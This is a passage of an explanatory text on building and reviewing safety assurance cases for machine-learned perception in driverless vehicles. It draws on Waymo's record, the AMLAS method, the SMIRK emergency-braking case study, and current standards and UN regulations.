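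Waymo's results may not carry over to new cities. In November it was operating in 13 areas, but its comparison with human drivers covers only five, none of which gets much snow. A clean record in a new city can also be weak evidence. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but at the human rate only about two would have happened in the 8.6 million miles its cars had driven there. Injury crashes are more common, so it takes far fewer miles to compare them. Against the average human rate of 3.77 per million miles, 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show a lower rate, as would 1.3 million miles with one.

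Waymo's analysis also pools data from all its software versions. The company replies that the latest miles dominate because the fleet has grown, and that studies of emergency braking pool data from different manufacturers. But an update changes the network and can introduce new misses while removing old ones. If a fleet drove 4 million miles a week, an assumed figure, about four weeks without a serious crash could show that a new version causes fewer of them than human drivers. The same demonstration for deaths would take more than a year, by which time the company would have replaced the software several times.

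An update can also fail to fix the problem it was written for. Waymo's June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June, four months before the closure near Burlingame. By late November, Waymo had recalled the whole fleet again and was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. The recall covered 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

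Developers get road experience with a new version only after the public has begun to share the road with it. Waymo therefore uses a safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and later uses its crash record to check whether that decision was right.

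## Building an assurance case for learned perception

Developers use an assurance case to explain why test results apply to the road. Without that explanation, the results can't show that a new release is safe enough.

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the shuttle stops in time for pedestrians who step into its path". *Evidence* is whatever bears on the claim, such as the results of 6,000 staged crossings. The *argument* is the set of reasons why the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the staged crossings resemble those on the shuttle's route. An *assumption* is something the case relies on but doesn't attempt to show, such as that the brakes meet their specification.

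The evidence about a detector often doesn't support the claim drawn from it. For example, if a detector finds 90 percent of the boxes, it doesn't follow that the car will brake for nine pedestrians out of ten. In a written assurance case, a reviewer can spot this gap and ask for evidence to fill it.

### Six stages for a learned component

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build such a case for one learned component. The University of York team divides the work into six stages, and each stage ends with a piece of the argument:

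| Stage | What developers must deliver | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component that don't depend on the technology | 50 metres from a crossing, it identifies people on or near the crossing and places them correctly |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they are the right ones | It identifies people with an accuracy of at least 93 percent, whatever their pose |
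| 3. Data management | Data requirements, three separate datasets and a record of how the team made them | Images from the height of the car's own camera, in all the light conditions it will meet |
| 4. Model learning | A trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | A network and a threshold, with reasons for the balance between misses and false alarms |
| 5. Model verification | Results for every requirement, on data the developers haven't seen | Results for blurred images and other hard cases |
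| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and a log of expected errors | The system ignores a gap of a few images when something briefly hides a pedestrian |

The 93 percent figure is only an example, and the method can't produce such a figure by itself. Hawkins and colleagues take the acceptable level of risk as an input and explicitly assume that other engineers have identified the system's safety requirements correctly. A defensible figure for stage 2 has to come from a calculation like Pai's for the taxiing aircraft, which starts from an accepted failure rate.

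In stage 3, developers have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness soon becomes impractical, since 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations to cover. Developers may leave gaps if they justify them. For example, nobody can safely film a young child crossing in front of a fast car. But that justification doesn't make the detector any better at finding children, so developers should address the gap later in the case, perhaps with a speed limit.

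For stage 5, a separate team collects images intended to make the model fail and hides them from the developers, who might otherwise fix the model's errors on those images without fixing the underlying weakness.

An example from stage 6 shows how easily an assumption can go unstated. A detector is right on only 80 percent of images, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. Hawkins and colleagues write that this compensates for the detector's errors, but they don't mention that it does so only if the errors are largely independent, as Si and colleagues' voting scheme also requires.

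### A case for 90 percent recall

Consider a driverless shuttle that runs on a fixed route, by day and in dry weather, at up to 20 km/h. Its camera detector has a recall of 90 percent per image. The top claim is that the shuttle harms a pedestrian in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. Four claims support it, and all the figures are invented:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
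|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | The camera channel misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100 | Counts of missed people, not missed images, at recorded and staged crossings | Misses that last for a whole crossing |
| Shared failures | The lidar channel finds 9 in 10 of the people the camera misses | Results from both channels at the same crossings, with labels that depend on neither | A parked van that blocks both |
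| Fallback | Short-range sensors in the bumper stop the shuttle in time for 9 in 10 of the people both channels miss | Track tests with the camera and lidar switched off | People who step out very close to the shuttle |
| Conditions | The other claims hold for everyone and in all conditions on the route | Separate results for children, half-hidden people and low sun, and a monitor that ends service when it rains | A group or condition that nobody listed |

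If the claims hold, the shuttle harms someone in 1 of every 10,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). This calculation doesn't use the 90 percent recall, so a detector with 80 percent recall would do just as well if it also missed no more than 1 pedestrian in 100.

Splitting up the top claim saves little testing. At 95 percent confidence, testers need about 300 crossings without a miss to support the claim about encounters. For the claim about shared failures, they need 29 people whom the camera missed and the lidar found. If the camera misses 1 person in 100, finding those 29 takes about 2,900 crossings. Both channels miss the same person only once in 1,000 crossings, so testing the fallback on 29 real cases would take 29,000 crossings, nearly as many as the 30,000 needed to test the top claim directly.

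Engineers will therefore want to test the bumper sensors by switching off the camera and lidar and sending a dummy across the track. This is a fair test for a typical pedestrian, but many of the people missed by both the camera and the lidar will have stepped out from behind something, which also leaves the bumper sensors the least time to respond. If the lidar finds only half of the people the camera misses, and the bumper sensors save only half of the rest, the shuttle harms someone in 25 of 10,000 encounters.

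The claim about shared failures is the weakest part of the assurance case. To stage realistic situations in which both detectors miss the same object, engineers would have to know what causes these misses, and they can't determine that from the design when both detectors are learned.

### SMIRK, a published case

Few complete assurance cases for learned perception are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one, published with the software and the images. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, and the team states that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

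When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage", built mainly around an autoencoder, then rejects any detection that doesn't resemble the training data. If the detection passes, the car brakes at full force.

The operational design domain covers only single-lane country roads at up to 70 km/h, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. Even for such a narrow domain, AMLAS required 34 items of documentation and data.

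The team identified two hazards. A missed pedestrian may die, although the driver can still brake. Braking for a "ghost" can also kill, and the driver can do nothing about it. These are the main requirements, with results from 208,884 images that the developers had not used:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93 percent | 96.1 percent | 94.4 percent |
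| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7 percent | 0.18 percent | 3.2 percent |
| False alarms per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1 percent as written, 3 percent as tested | 0.13 percent | 2.3 percent |

The detector alone raised too many false alarms. The safety cage fixed that, but it also rejected detections of real people. Within 50 metres of the car, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. The cage caused no extra misses farther away.

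The verification images contained three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses caused by the cage, probably because his work clothes differed from the casual and business clothes worn by the three adults in its training data. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, so a single rejection can make SMIRK miss a pedestrian for the whole encounter.

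Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but it did not meet their original sequence requirement, which allowed two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences. They tested against 3 percent instead and gave no reason for the change. The 93 percent target is also weaker than it looks, because the team took it from the example in AMLAS and checked that SMIRK could achieve it, rather than deriving it from an accepted rate of harm.

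In simulation, the whole SMIRK system braked as soon as it should in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 58 km/h, and braking barely slowed the car. SMIRK also passed 25 more pedestrian runs with slightly altered numbers, and it never braked for a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid. If the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample of encounters, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6 percent of encounters.

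The team acknowledges much of what it left open. It has not worked out how the case would change for a real car. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the scenes contained almost nothing that a network could mistake for a person. The cage could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders at close range, so the team switched it off within 10 metres.

The industrial partners were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team therefore removed most of the record of who had contributed what, although a real assurance case needs someone accountable for each claim.

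### Cases that confirm what their authors want

The SMIRK team had no product to sell and published its data, yet it judged a requirement to be met when its own results fell short of it. A company with a launch date has a stronger incentive to conclude that its system meets its requirements.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" and treated the case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson has argued that the format encourages this, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that supports this and overlook the rest.

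Independent review is the usual reply. It helped with SMIRK, where verification was led by engineers from a company that hadn't developed the model, although that company belonged to the same project. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job. Reviewers therefore need a duty to look for faults as well as a separate employer.

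Bloomfield and Rushby build that duty into the case with *defeaters*, explicit reasons why a claim might be false. Whoever writes the case has to answer each one with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A defeater for SMIRK might be "the safety cage rejects some kinds of people more than others". To answer it, the team would have had to compare the groups, and the construction worker would have stood out. Defeaters still depend on someone thinking of them, so outsiders and people with experience of accidents should help write them.

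### Doubt in many links

A long argument can be weak even if each step looks strong. If a case needs ten claims to be true and an assessor is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent if the doubts are independent. If the assessor does not know how the doubts are related, they can only add up the ten doubts of 5 percent, which guarantees only that the chance is at least 50 percent.

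Doubt about the argument also limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim. Suppose an assessor has a doubt $x$ that the case is sound. If it is sound, the shuttle causes harm in at most a share $y$ of encounters, and if it isn't, in at most a share $z$. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le (1-x)\,y + x\,z$$

With $x$ at 5 percent and $y$ at 1 in 10,000, the bound depends mostly on $z$. If an unsound case could mean harm in every encounter, the bound is 5 percent, about 500 times the objective. If simpler evidence shows that even an unsound case would mean harm in at most 1 in 100 encounters, the bound falls to 6 in 10,000. A modest test of the whole vehicle is therefore valuable, even when it falls far short of proving the top claim, because it limits the risk if the more sophisticated part of the argument is wrong.

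Some researchers want to calculate confidence in an entire case from scores for its parts. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen such methods and found examples in which each gave implausible results. The scores are also mostly based on judgement. Rough numbers are useful for finding the claim that contributes the most doubt, but a precise figure for the whole case, such as 97.3 percent confidence, means very little.

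### Retraining and evidence from service

Retraining changes the weights throughout a network, so test results for the old version don't automatically apply to the new one. Suppose the old detector missed 10 people in 10,000 test encounters and the new one misses 8. Those 8 may be people the old one found, so developers have to compare the two versions person by person.

Much of the assurance case still holds after developers update the model, because the hazards, the requirements and most of the test scenarios don't depend on the weights. The results of stages 4 and 5 do, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat stage 6 for every update. Testers also need new verification images once developers have used failures on the old ones to improve the next version. A company that updates its software every few weeks needs to automate most of this work, or it will be tempted to argue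 that each change is too small to matter.

Developers can also check claims after launch with *safety performance indicators*, measurements tied to particular claims in the case. On the shuttle, if the bumper sensors trigger an emergency stop for a pedestrian, the camera and lidar probably both missed that person. The case allows one such miss in 1,000 encounters, so five stops in the first 1,000 would be strong evidence that the claim about shared failures is false, possibly before anyone gets hurt. Emergency stops don't reveal people whom all the sensors miss, so the operator also needs reports of collisions and complaints.

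### What standards and regulators require

ISO/PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers start with an assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI system, and link each safety requirement to data requirements. They test the AI system alone and then within the larger system, and monitor it in operation. They must get any modified AI system approved again before releasing it.

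Abbaspour and colleagues also give numbers in their example of a detector that judges whether a car is on a suitable road. They require at least 99 percent correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, 99 percent would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours. The two limits are compatible only if they measure different things, and a recall of 90 percent causes the same problem.

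UL 4600, the American standard that the Bremen railway team relied on, is also voluntary. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment and safety performance indicators. It lists many topics that the safety case must address but doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them and verify that the model still works on new data. Applicants propose their own performance targets, based on how serious a failure would be. The guidance isn't binding, and in November 2025 EASA put more detailed specifications out for comment.

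The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules should take effect about a month later. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service.

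Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers have to support that claim with a safety case that the authorities can review. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to make the comparison with a human driver, without favouring any one approach. A candidate amendment on GlobalAutoRegs would add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, which a blind spot in a shared network could cause.

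None of these four sets of rules appears to contain a minimum detection rate. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft UN rules had no single performance metric that a system must reach. The adopted rules also exclude assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they wouldn't apply to a system like SMIRK.

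An older UN rule for assisted driving, Regulation No. 152 on automatic emergency braking in cars, comes closer to setting a required rate. It includes pass-or-fail track tests, and a car may fail no more than 10 percent of its runs with pedestrians. The limit applies to whole encounters under specified test conditions, and to a system that backs up a driver.
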